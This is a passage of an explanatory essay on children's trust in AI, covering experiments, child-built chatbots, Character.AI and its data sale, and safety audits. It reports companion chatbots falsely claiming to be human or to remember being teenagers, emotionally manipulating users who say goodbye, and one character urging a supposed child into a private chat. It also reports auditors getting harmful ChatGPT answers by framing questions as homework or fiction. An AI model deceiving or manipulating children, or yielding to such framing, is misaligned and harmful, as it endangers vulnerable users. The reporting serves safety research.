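| Type of question | Age | Average score | Times children chose ChatGPT, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 6 | 2.23 | 4.6 |
| Factual | 8 | 2.09 | 4.5 |
| Interpreting people | 6 | 2.74 | 4.9 |
| Interpreting people | 8 | 2.83 | 4.9 |
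| Personal | 6 | −2.60 | 2.2 |
| Personal | 8 | −4.26 | 1.4 |

The children showed some good sense on personal questions, since a parent remembers a child's first word and ChatGPT has no record of it. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Lee and See would call this specificity, because the children's trust depended on what they were asking about. Eight-year-olds made this distinction more clearly than six-year-olds.

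It is harder to say whether the children chose well on questions about people. Astor and colleagues made no prediction about these questions because children might see them either as a human speciality or as having objectively correct answers. The children chose ChatGPT slightly more often for these questions than for factual ones, but the difference was not significant. If a child asks why someone is staring at her, a parent may know that the person is a classmate who quarrelled with her last week. ChatGPT would have this information only if she mentioned it, and the researchers had told it not to ask follow-up questions. Nobody can mark its answers right or wrong as they could an answer about the distance to the moon, so an accuracy requirement would be hard to apply to them.

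Most of the children (82%) said that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The share was 94% among the eight-year-olds, which implies about 69% among the six-year-olds. Yet 51% said that ChatGPT knew more than their parents, 26% that they knew the same amount, and 23%, including only one eight-year-old, that their parents knew more. Astor and colleagues describe a "developmental paradox" in which older children trust AI more relative to their parents while also being more aware that it makes mistakes.

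This may be less of a paradox than it seems, because a source can make mistakes and still be the best one available. For example, a child who has seen her father guess the distance to the moon might reasonably try ChatGPT. The children's actual choices also changed little with age on factual questions, and shifted towards parents on personal ones. The evidence that trust in AI grew with age comes mainly from the question about who knows more.

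The experiment was also limited to one AI system in one city, and the researchers saw the two age groups at different times. During the experiment, the children had more time to warm up with ChatGPT than with their parents, and they may have enjoyed the novelty. Nobody asked them why they chose as they did, so a child who found talking to an iPad more fun than phoning her mother would get the same score as one who thought it knew more.

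### Asking a device and believing it

In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose whether to learn about obscure animals from a person or from an Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant. The children preferred to ask the Echo but did not believe it more than the person. Choosing whom to ask is different from believing the answer, so the Uppsala children's choices may overstate their trust in ChatGPT.

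Larger experiments have since found that children preferred devices both when choosing whom to ask and when choosing between explanations. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested 310 American children aged 4 to 6. The children compared the voice assistant they knew most about (Alexa, Siri or Google) with another child in one experiment and with a teacher in a second. For each of five topics, such as rain or electricity, they said whom they would ask. An experimenter then read them an explanation from each source, and they chose the one they preferred.

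One explanation was always better than the other. For example, the better one for fish was that they take in water through their gills and absorb oxygen from it. The worse one was the circular explanation that fish breathe underwater and do not live on land. Half the children heard the better explanations from the assistant, and the rest heard them from the child or teacher.

In both experiments, more children preferred the assistant to the teacher, both for asking questions and for explanations. They rated the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but rated the teacher's as good only when they were the better ones. Children were evenly split on who was better at answering science questions when the teacher gave the better explanations, but favoured the assistant when it gave them.

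Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations. That is a little too strong, because those who favoured the assistant's explanations over the teacher's were more likely to do so when its explanations were better. The comparison was also uneven, because the children had picked an assistant they knew, but the teacher was only a picture of someone who taught at their school. Six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, perhaps because they had more experience of classrooms.

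Other work suggests that trust in devices grows with age. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that 6-year-olds trusted voice assistants more than 4- and 5-year-olds did. Adults trusted them more than the children did, so a preference for devices is not just a mistake children make. Both children and adults were more inclined to ask the assistants about nature than about social matters, unlike the Uppsala children with ChatGPT. The difference could be due to the questions, the alternative source or the technology. Technology could matter because a chatbot can talk about people's feelings much more fluently than an older voice assistant could.

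In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise their research with thousands of children. They report that by age 7, children often prefer technology to friends, teachers and other adults as a source of facts. The preference covers science, current events and even predictions about the future, although Google can look up past events but can only find people's forecasts of future ones. *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025) examined such predictions by having 164 children aged 7 to 10 compare Google with a person on past, present and future events.

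Children's idea of what a device could know may change with age. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) tested whether children trusted and remembered statements from an unfamiliar voice assistant and from a person. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021), a talk on the same subject, reported that children aged 4 and 5 trusted the assistant to provide personal information about the researcher and thought of it as more human-like than older children did. Children aged 7 and 8 trusted it on science and culture. The older children trusted the assistant on more suitable subjects, but they did not necessarily trust it less.

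Even older children do not prefer machines for everything, so age cannot be the only factor. Murugavel and Girouard studied 125 children aged 7 to 14 in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* and found that they preferred people to chatbots for questions about health.

### Location tracking and the leak

Children cannot see a machine share their information. Girouard and Gelman tested what children think when someone explains it. They showed children aged 4 to 17, and adults, how a tracking device works, and checked that the children understood that someone could use a computer to see where a tagged object was. They then asked how acceptable it was to track someone else's belongings, such as a backpack or a dog's collar.

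Before about age 11, children thought of trackers almost only as a way to find lost things and showed no unease. Adults consistently objected, and some mentioned stalking or theft. The children's answer makes some sense, since a tracker does help find a lost dog. But Girouard and Gelman got similar results when they described a stranger looking at someone's photos online, which did not benefit the owner. Children also often blamed the person who had put the information online.

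If the child in the homework example is seven, telling her about the leak might make little difference. She might see nothing wrong with strangers reading what she typed, or blame herself for typing it. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, she would have the cue but not know how to interpret it, and a privacy notice in simple words would not solve that problem by itself.

Younger children's answers about passwords in the storytelling experiment and about permission in the K-AI study suggest that they have some idea of privacy. They may understand rules about secrets and permission before they worry about where information goes after they share it. The difference could also come from the questions, because it is easier to agree that someone should ask permission when there is no competing concern, such as a lost dog.

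Reaching the age of 11 doesn't guarantee caution either. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports an Australian government survey from early 2026 in which about a third of 1,950 people aged 10 to 17 said they had disclosed personal information to AI. Some may have known the risks and decided that the help was worth it. A teenager can dislike the idea of a stranger tracking her bag and still tell a chatbot about her illness, because she chose to tell it and needs an answer.

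### Which requirements children can perceive

The experiments suggest that children perceive different requirements at different ages. The ages in the table are approximate because it combines studies of different children, machines and countries.

| Requirement | Age | What the children perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where the child knows the right answer | 3 to 5 | They noticed wrong names for familiar objects and used them to decide whom to trust |
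| Accuracy, in a puzzle the child is still learning | 5 to 8 | Most recognised whether a robot gave good or bad advice, but teams followed bad advice anyway |
| Good explanations | 4 to 6 | They judged teachers by the quality of their explanations more consistently than voice assistants |
| Openness about limits: what the system can know | 4 to 8 | Children of 7 and 8 had a better idea than those of 4 and 5 |
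| Openness about limits: that the system makes mistakes | 6 to 8 | About two thirds knew this at 6, and nearly all at 8 |
| Privacy | About 11 and over | Unease about tracking appeared, though many teenagers still share personal information with AI |

None of these experiments tested whether children can perceive several of the ethical requirements, such as fairness and security. A child of any age would find it difficult to judge fairness alone. If a chatbot explained fractions more patiently to boys than to girls, each pupil would see only their own conversations. To notice the difference, they would have to compare notes with classmates or rely on a tester who had compared hundreds of conversations. Security would also be difficult to judge, since a child cannot see whether a company has protected its servers.

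Children can also notice behavior that meets an ethical requirement and trust the machine less because of it. Voice assistants often answer "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or the tooth fairy, and MIT Technology Review reports that this makes them seem less trustworthy to children. A five-year-old might trust a chatbot more if it invented an answer. Admitting ignorance is part of being open about a system's limits, so a company that improved its chatbot in this way could make it more trustworthy by the ethical definition but less trustworthy by the one based on user perception.

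Social trust does not fit in the table because it matches no requirement that these machines met. Almost all the children said that Haru could be their friend, whether it had helped them with the puzzle or made it harder. A school could therefore learn much more about a chatbot from a seven-year-old's complaint that it gets her sums wrong than from her saying that it is her friend.

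## Chatbots that children built to give wrong answers

Children who build a chatbot decide what it is for, so they can judge it as designers as well as users. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Deniz Ozturk and colleagues had 115 learners aged 7 to 18 make 119 chatbots, and asked many of the learners what made a chatbot trustworthy. Some of the middle-school children built chatbots to give wrong answers, and one of them still called such a chatbot trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. That reasoning suggests a third definition of trustworthiness, based on whether a system fulfils its intended purpose rather than on ethical requirements or user perception.

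### Teaching children how agents work

Earlier workshops taught children how conversational agents work and measured whether their trust changed. Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, had middle- and high-school students program their own agents for a week. Afterwards the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it. Those who found Alexa friendlier also tended to find it more trustworthy.

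*What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2022) studied 49 children and parents from eight countries in two-day online workshops. On the first day, participants built agents that answered questions about carbon footprints. On the second, they discussed how technology affects society. After the discussion, the children, aged 11 to 17, trusted agents' answers slightly more than before (0.25 points on a five-point scale, *p* = 0.021). There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say whether the discussion caused this.

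*Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) examines the same workshops and cites two studies with the opposite effect, in which children trusted robots less after lessons on the robots' social impact or on how people program them. A rise or fall in trust does not by itself show whether that trust became better calibrated.

About a quarter of the written answers in the online workshops described a change in trust, most often because the writer had learned where agents get their information. Of the reasons people gave for these changes, 39% concerned predictability, 32% competence and 29% integrity. Nobody mentioned benevolence. Predictability is the closest of these to faithfulness to purpose, because someone who has programmed an agent has a good idea of what it should do next.

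### The chatbot builder

LUMI, the tool Ozturk and colleagues developed, has text boxes for a chatbot's purpose, character, tone and rules. It also has four sliders, each with low, medium and high settings.

| Slider | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | States answers outright ("The answer is...") |
| Transparency | Answers without mentioning limits | Volunteers its scope, sources and doubts |
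| Formality | Casual | Formal and precise |
| Assertiveness | Gives way when the user disagrees | Holds its position unless the user shows it a contradictory source |

The sliders change how a chatbot talks but not its underlying knowledge. Children could check an answer by looking at a separate bar showing the model's confidence, having a second model review the claims, or comparing two models side by side. They also tested each other's chatbots. The youngest group used a simpler version, ToyTalk, which turned a photo of a toy into a character they could talk to.

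LUMI also inserted errors without telling the children. A separate model graded each child's instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the tool rewrote the chatbot's replies to be false but still fluent, and it stopped when the instructions improved. The researchers added the errors because children need to see mistakes to learn to spot them.

The hidden errors make some of the children's conclusions hard to interpret. One middle-school child added the rule "always double-check information before telling it to the user" and found that it helped a lot. The rule may have made the model more careful, or it may have made the instructions specific enough to turn off the inserted errors. In the second case, the child learned something about LUMI rather than about chatbots in general.

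### Wrong on purpose

The middle-school children each designed an academic chatbot and a hobby chatbot. Of their 34 hobby chatbots, 5 were meant to give incorrect answers and 5 to give nonsense or go off topic. One child's statement of purpose ended "Never admit you're wrong". Another just wanted to see whether they could make a chatbot give wrong answers, and reported that "it does work pretty well".

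A third child had made a "science GPT" and a "false GPT". The child called them both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

Ozturk and colleagues attribute this view to "some" children but quote only this one expressing it. The interviewers also asked the children how trustworthy their own chatbots were, which invites generous answers. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the youngest group, cites evidence that young children value things they made more than equivalent things made by others. Classmates had no such reason to favor these chatbots, and they rated chatbots' trustworthiness on worksheets, but the study does not give their ratings for the ten chatbots.

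The errors LUMI inserted may even have helped the "false GPT" give wrong answers. If the child's instructions were vague, LUMI would have made the chatbot's answers false whether or not the model followed them.

One interview cannot show how common the idea is, but the idea is clear enough to assess. The rest of the study gives some evidence of how it fits with children's other beliefs about trust.

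### How the children set the sliders

The table gives the average final settings, where 1 is low, 2 is medium (the default) and 3 is high.

| | Elementary school | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 76 | 24 | 15 |
| Ages | 7–9 | 10–13 | 14–18 |
| Setting | School summer programme, 13 days | Two-day camp at a university | Online, five sessions over six weeks |
| Chatbots | 44 | 58 | 17 |
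| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Formality | 2.18 | 1.90 | 2.29 |

High-school students chose significantly less confidence and more transparency than either younger group. Middle-school children chose the least formality. The groups did not differ significantly in assertiveness.

Younger children may have thought that a trustworthy chatbot should sound certain. The joke chatbots cannot explain the middle-school children's high average for confidence, because their academic chatbots averaged 2.69, slightly above their overall average. A joke chatbot could in principle raise the average, since one child turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, but set the academic chatbot's confidence to medium so that it would accept corrections. Not knowing that chatbots make things up cannot fully explain the high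 average either, because the middle-school children reported understanding this much better by the end of the camp.

The differences may have little to do with age. Each group had its own setting, timetable, lessons and version of the activities, so Ozturk and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory. A teenager who has had weeks to think about hallucinations might choose more transparency than one who has had two days.

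The paper's numbers also vary, though not in ways that affect the main case. It counts 76 children in the youngest group but lists 45 second-graders and 33 third-graders, 78 in total. Xiao and colleagues explain that one family declined to take part in the research and one child left after the first week. The paper gives the group's ages as 8 to 9 in one place and 7 to 9 in another. It also quotes a "P25" from a group of 24, though the label may just be an identification number.

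### Seven dimensions of trustworthiness

Ozturk and colleagues interviewed the two older groups and sorted their views, along with comments from peer-testing worksheets, into seven design dimensions. The last column applies each dimension to a chatbot that confidently gives wrong answers and never admits they are wrong.

| Dimension | What the children thought builds trust | Does the wrong-answer chatbot have it? |
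|---|---|---|
| Response style | Confidence that matches accuracy, and explanations that help users spot errors | No |
| Behavioural boundaries | Clear rules, such as not making things up, and staying within its expertise | It can follow rules, but not that one |
| Knowledge sources | Answers based on documents that users can check | No |
| Persona and tone | A manner that suits the user and the task | Possibly |
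| Purpose and role | Doing what it is for | Yes |
| User agency and model | Users who know the subject or can test the chatbot, and a good underlying model | Depends on the user |
| Error handling | Admitting and correcting mistakes | No |

Purpose is the only dimension on which the chatbot clearly succeeds. Everyone interviewed mentioned more than one dimension, and many described how the dimensions interact. For example, a high-school student found that a chatbot with high confidence and assertiveness kept defending a false statement when corrected, but accepted the correction when both were at medium. So the idea that a chatbot only has to fulfil its purpose does not fairly summarize what these children believed.

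(The number of more detailed themes within the seven dimensions is uncertain. The paper mentions 18 in most places and 19 in its conclusion, and its table lists 17.)

Privacy is not among the dimensions, but LUMI had no field for it. The interviewers also asked which of the tool's features affected trust, so a child who cared about privacy had little reason to bring it up. The Italian children who answered the K-AI questionnaire did want systems to ask before using their data.

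### What the youngest children expected

Nobody interviewed the youngest children, so the evidence about them comes from their teachers and from records of what they typed or said to their toys. It shows that the children often expected a toy to stay as they had designed it. Xiao and colleagues, who call such expectations "interactional commitments", found 58 episodes in which a toy's behaviour clashed with what a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted its identity, and the children almost always tried to restore the toy they had designed. One told a toy, "Your name is Will," and later checked that it remembered.

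Some children also objected to false answers. When a toy said that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* hadn't eaten anything on Thursday, one child told it "you're lying" and demanded the truth. But the children had given their toys the job of telling that story, so it is unclear whether the child objected because the answer was false or because the toy had failed to do its job.

The two are easier to tell apart in an anecdote that a teacher told Ozturk and colleagues. A child said they could not trust a chatbot modeled on a character from a story the class had read, because the character had eaten other people's whole picnic. If the character is greedy in the story, the chatbot was playing its part well. The child distrusted it anyway, apparently because of how the character treated people. Many of the rules children wrote for their own toys were also about conduct: 41 of 71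 toys were not to be rude or mean, and 27 were not to hurt anyone.

### Did the chatbots do what they were meant to do?

Faithfulness to purpose has an advantage over a definition based on user perception, because someone other than the user can check it. Ozturk and colleagues had a language model rate 1,568 messages from 61 of the older groups' chatbots on a scale from 1 to 4. In an earlier test, its ratings had exactly matched human ratings 83% of the time. The ratings measured whether chatbots followed their designs, so a chatbot designed to give wrong answers could get the top rating for doing so.

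| Criterion | Average | Messages that passed (3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the user's message | 3.00 | 64% |
| Keeps to its character and tone | 2.86 | 69% |
| Follows its rules | 3.06 | 62% |
| Serves its stated purpose | 2.47 | 45% |

The chatbots' overall average was 2.84, and only about a third averaged 3 or more. If a trustworthy chatbot is one that does what it was built to do, most of these fell short. Middle-school hobby chatbots, the group that includes the ten joke chatbots, scored lowest, averaging 2.56 overall and 2.30 for purpose. The study does not report separate scores for the ten, so the child who was happy with both chatbots may have been right about them, but such confidence was not justified for the group as a whole.

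However, the scores for purpose may be too harsh. A message gets 4 only if it fully addresses the chatbot's purpose, and a polite reply to "hello" does little to teach science. A better test would rate whole conversations.

### Faithfulness, reliability, accuracy and honesty

A chatbot is accurate if its answers are true and reliable if it behaves the same way each time. It is honest if it does not mislead the user about the world or itself. A chatbot can be faithful to its purpose without being accurate or honest. How useful its reliability is depends on what the user knows.

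Suppose three chatbots each answer 20 true-or-false questions. One pupil knows what each chatbot is for and reverses the answers of any that are meant to give wrong answers, while another believes every answer.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Score of the pupil who knows | Score of the pupil who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to be right, and always is | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Built to be wrong, and always is | 0 | 20 | 0 |
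| Built to be wrong, but fails half the time | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To the pupil who knows, a chatbot that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The unfaithful chatbot is worse for her, although it gives more correct answers. For the other pupil, the faithful chatbot is the worst of the three. (Reversing answers works only for questions with two options. If a chatbot gives the wrong capital of Australia, even the pupil who knows has only ruled out one city.)

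The child who made the "false GPT" knew it gave wrong answers, but a classmate who opened it without being told would not. Labelling the chatbot as a joke would make it honest, though still inaccurate. That label would be hard to reconcile with an instruction never to admit being wrong.

### Is it a mistake?

The child's reasoning fits part of Simion and Kelp's account, because the "false GPT" fulfils its design function. But Simion and Kelp give priority to etiological function, which comes from the history of such artefacts. If people keep using chatbots for their useful answers, the "false GPT" fails to do what chatbots should do, even though it works as designed.

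This verdict depends on what kind of thing the "false GPT" is. Trick candles that relight themselves are not defective, because people buy them for the joke. If the "false GPT" is like a trick candle, giving wrong answers may be its function in both senses. It is not clear from the account whether it is, and the child and an unsuspecting classmate could reasonably disagree.

In their later reply to critics, Kelp and Simion accept that something can be trustworthy in a bad role. For example, a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered is a trustworthy gang member. They would presumably also accept "a trustworthy giver of wrong answers". They hold that moral norms govern how people use an AI system but don't affect how trustworthy it is. A teacher could therefore agree with the child that the chatbot is trustworthy and still keep it out of science lessons.

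The gang member's boss can trust him, but his victim cannot, so calling him "trustworthy" without saying in what role or to whom would be misleading. Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, which Simion and Kelp discuss, addresses this problem better. She holds that trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, and that taking on a role can create commitments. Someone who presents a chatbot as a source of answers arguably makes a commitment to the people who ask it questions, whatever the designer privately intended. By the standard of *Network of AI and trustworthy*, the "false GPT" may pass as reliable technology, but its maker is trustworthy only if users know that it was built to give wrong answers.

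Lee and See tie trust to the goals of the person who trusts, so both sides have a point. The chatbot helped its maker, whose goal was to produce wrong answers, but it works against a classmate who wants to know how far away the moon is. Calling the chatbot trustworthy is therefore defensible for anyone who knows and shares its purpose, but it is a mistake for the child or anyone else to treat that judgment as advice to other users.

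The difference matters more for products than for school projects. If a company designed the invented homework chatbot to collect pupils' conversations and sell them, the leak would be part of the chatbot's purpose, and faithfulness to that purpose would count in its favour. That faithfulness would give parents a reason to trust the chatbot only if they knew its purpose and accepted it.

With LUMI, the children were users who did not know the tool's purpose. When LUMI rewrote a correct answer into a false one, it was working as the researchers had designed it to. A child who trusted it and believed that answer was still wrong.

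## Companion chatbots used by children and teenagers

Children who use a commercial chatbot may not know what the company wants from their conversations, which matters most with companion chatbots. *Talking to machines*, a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes AI companions, which companies typically present as sources of connection, friendship and emotional support, from AI assistants, which are for tasks, information and learning. The distinction is becoming less clear because both now have features such as memory and personalisation.

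A child can deeply trust a companion chatbot that fails requirements on privacy, safety and honesty. Character.AI, an app with thousands of AI characters to talk to, is a well-documented example.

### What minors did on Character.AI

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that a huge number of Character.AI's users were underage. Many had intimate conversations with its characters, which acted as friends, therapists and confidants, and sometimes as romantic or sexual partners. Other uses were more ordinary. Children and Screens' research summary *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth* lists a 2026 study by Blake, Carter and Velloso on how young people use Character.AI for "fun, feels, and finding themselves".

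Several lawsuits alleged that the platform pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after what Harrison Dupré describes as a breakdown closely tied to the boy's romantic and sexual relationship with a character. The company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026, but the settlements do not establish whether the allegations were true.

Futurism describes a test by the British charity Internet Matters in which a researcher posed as a teenager who was fighting with her parents. A Character.AI chatbot responded kindly but falsely implied that it had once been a teenager, saying, "I remember feeling so trapped at your age."

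In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes one Character.AI character that answered, "Yes, I am," and another, playing Oscar Wilde, that claimed to be "quite human". Anyone who chooses to talk to Wilde presumably knows he is dead, so the second claim may be play more than deception. A chatbot's false memory is harder to excuse, because it came in reply to someone who seemed to need help.

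*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by Brinsa, describes a more serious test from a bankruptcy filing. A researcher posed as a 12-year-old in a chat with a character that claimed to be 21. The app's filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange but did not end the conversation, and the character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, writing that "no one can see us".

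In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. The ban goes much further than a warning, but it works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

### The sale of the chat histories

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, went bankrupt less than a year later. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) covers the first weeks of the case, and Harrison Dupré and Brinsa cover the bidding.

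| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | The company files for bankruptcy in Delaware and plans to sell its assets |
| 27 October | The US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, asks for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on which data the company can sell |
| 30 October | The judge does not require an ombudsman but encourages the company to consider one |
| 14 November | The company picks Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before, as its opening bidder |
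| 24 November | The company names an investment fund, Octave, as the bidder's backer |
| 3 December | News breaks of a deal with the same bidder |

The source for the last row is Dent (2026), *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The opening bid was $10 million for the app, its AI models, the user accounts, the advertising data and the chats. According to Brinsa, the bid depended on a court order that would let the chats be transferred without asking users again. Disney bid separately for a licence to some of the technology and says the licence would give it no access to user data.

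Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C. had also asked for an ombudsman, and in November 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They claim the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. If they are right, the bid, which also covered the app and the models, came to less than 50 cents per American account.

The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, and it may be right about the policy. Someone filling in a checklist could then truthfully record that the company had told users about such transfers, and the privacy requirement would look satisfied. But as Brinsa puts it, "Nobody reads a privacy policy as a will". Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that families never imagined these conversations would be auctioned. ISO defines trustworthiness by stakeholders' expectations,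 so a transfer that the policy allows could still make the product untrustworthy. A requirement that children's confidences stay with the company that received them would lead to the same conclusion, but only if someone thought to add it.

The sale also raises a problem for the view that trust in a chatbot is really trust in its maker. A teenager who trusted Character Technologies in 2024 could not have judged a buyer that did not exist until November 2026.

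### Ofcom's research on artificial intimacy

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published a discussion paper on AI companions on 24 November 2026. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) combines the paper with evidence on how people in the UK use companions and what this could mean for online safety. A survey came out the same day. According to the summary of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), young people lead UK adoption of chatbots, and both children and adults use them for companionship.

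*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online safety organisation Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Two of the figures below come from the Irish organisation's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026).

| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
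| Used a chatbot in the previous six months | 81% | Internet users aged 8 to 17 |
| Used one for schoolwork or homework | 53% | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 |
| Used one for company or someone to talk to | 9% | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 |
| Felt supported by the chatbot they used | 69% | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 |
| Had ever roleplayed with a chatbot | 35% | Recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17 |

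(Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the ages for the first figure as 11 to 17.)

About 7% of children online (9% of 81%) report using chatbots for company, but the question may miss some of this use. A child who opens a chatbot for maths and then asks why her friend has stopped talking to her might report only the homework. The 69% figure may overstate emotional support, since a child could feel supported because a chatbot explained fractions patiently. In an earlier report, Ofcom (2026) found that 11% of all children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

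Other surveys asked why children confide in chatbots. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a British poll for Vodafone of children aged 11 to 16, in which 33% had told a chatbot something they would not tell their parents, teachers or friends. The children mentioned its friendly tone and a feeling that it was safer than talking to a person. Children told Internet Matters (2025) that chatbots did not judge them, and 12% said they had no one else to speak to. The Decoder reports that this share was 23% among children with special educational needs or health problems. These children were also nearly three times as likely as others to use companions such as Character.AI.

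Ofcom's earlier report found that children had a limited understanding of how AI works, but they do not seem to be confused about everything. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of teenagers aged 13 to 18 in which 56% believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. Younger children make similar distinctions. In a German study by Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer, summarised by Children of the Digital Age, most primary school children believed that a chatbot genuinely wanted to help them. Many trusted it to tell the truth, but fewer trusted it to keep a secret.

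In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the belief that a chatbot wants to help is a belief in its benevolence. The doubt about secrets is more encouraging, but it may not affect behaviour much, since most of the children in the storytelling experiment gave away the password.

### Warmth, availability and apparent secrecy

Character.AI and similar apps have three qualities that a child can easily notice. Each can raise her opinion of a companion chatbot even when the chatbot fails an ethical requirement that is hard for her to check.

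| What the child notices | Why she might trust it more | Requirement | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is warm | It seems to understand her | Honesty | It claims to be human or to remember being her age |
| It is always available | It answers at 2 a.m. | Safety | It presses her to stay, or its answers get worse as the conversation goes on |
| Nobody else is in the conversation | It seems to keep secrets | Privacy | The company stores what she typed and later sells it |

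Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led an audit, published in 2025, of how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. The audit checked whether a reply contained at least one form of emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something important. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) reports the results.

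| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| Flourish | 0% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |

Excluding Flourish, a well-being app, the companion apps answered an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with pressure to stay. Character.AI did so for about one in four. In experiments with 3,458 American adults, the most effective of these replies produced up to 16 times as many further messages as an ordinary goodbye. The typical effect was smaller, and the experiments did not include children. Flourish's polite goodbyes show that the pressure is a design choice, but they don't make the app suitable for children.

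Longer conversations can also be riskier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), about one reply in 30 from mainstream systems was high-risk. Mainstream companions did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations continued. The longest conversations had only ten prompts, and a teenager might send far more than that in an evening.

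Character.AI was untrustworthy for minors under the requirements definition. The evidence is strongest on honesty and on safety in the tests. The company disputes that the sale breaches its policy, and no trial has decided the claims about suicide. Under the perception definition, trustworthiness depends on the user, and the app was highly trustworthy for a teenager who told a character what she told nobody else. Surveys of chatbots in general cannot show how many such teenagers there were.

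As with the homework chatbot after its leak, that teenager would have continued to think well of the app until she heard about the auction, even though the company had been storing her conversations all along.

### An audit with accounts for 13-year-olds

Children also take personal problems to general-purpose assistants. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and campaign group, tested ChatGPT with four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Brinsa reports that the researchers asked the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They started a new conversation for every question and judged whether each answer was harmful.

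| Stage | Answers tested | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 120 | 49 (41%) |
| Up to 20 more minutes of trying, where the first answer was safe | 71 | 49 (69%) |
| Harmful at either stage | 120 | 98 (82%) |

In the second stage, the researchers often described their question as homework, research or fiction. The 82% therefore measures how well the safeguards resist a persistent user. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. The researchers also chose the questions and judged the answers themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method is not applied consistently across companies' products.

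Still, it took no tricks to get the 41%. Some of the harmful answers included details of where to get help, so a parent who glanced at the screen and saw a helpline number might have felt reassured. Those answers would also have met a checklist requirement that the system refer users to crisis services.

### Did the alerts reach parents?

The researchers had linked each of the four accounts to a parent's account at least a day earlier. OpenAI's system looks for signs that a teenager might self-harm, and trained reviewers then decide whether to warn the parent, who does not see the conversation.

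Warnings reached the British and Irish parent accounts within 15 minutes of the researchers' first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had received nothing when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the tests. No parent account got an alert about eating disorders, although half of the first answers on that subject were harmful.

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had received an alert about disordered eating a month earlier, on a paid account. In October they reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and that a user could discuss suicide on a new account for up to an hour without triggering one. The quick alerts in Britain and Ireland don't fit this pattern. Because so few accounts were tested and outsiders can't see which conversations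 reached a reviewer, they can't tell whether the difference is due to the country, the type of account or chance. The alerts sometimes work, but not reliably enough for parents to depend on them.

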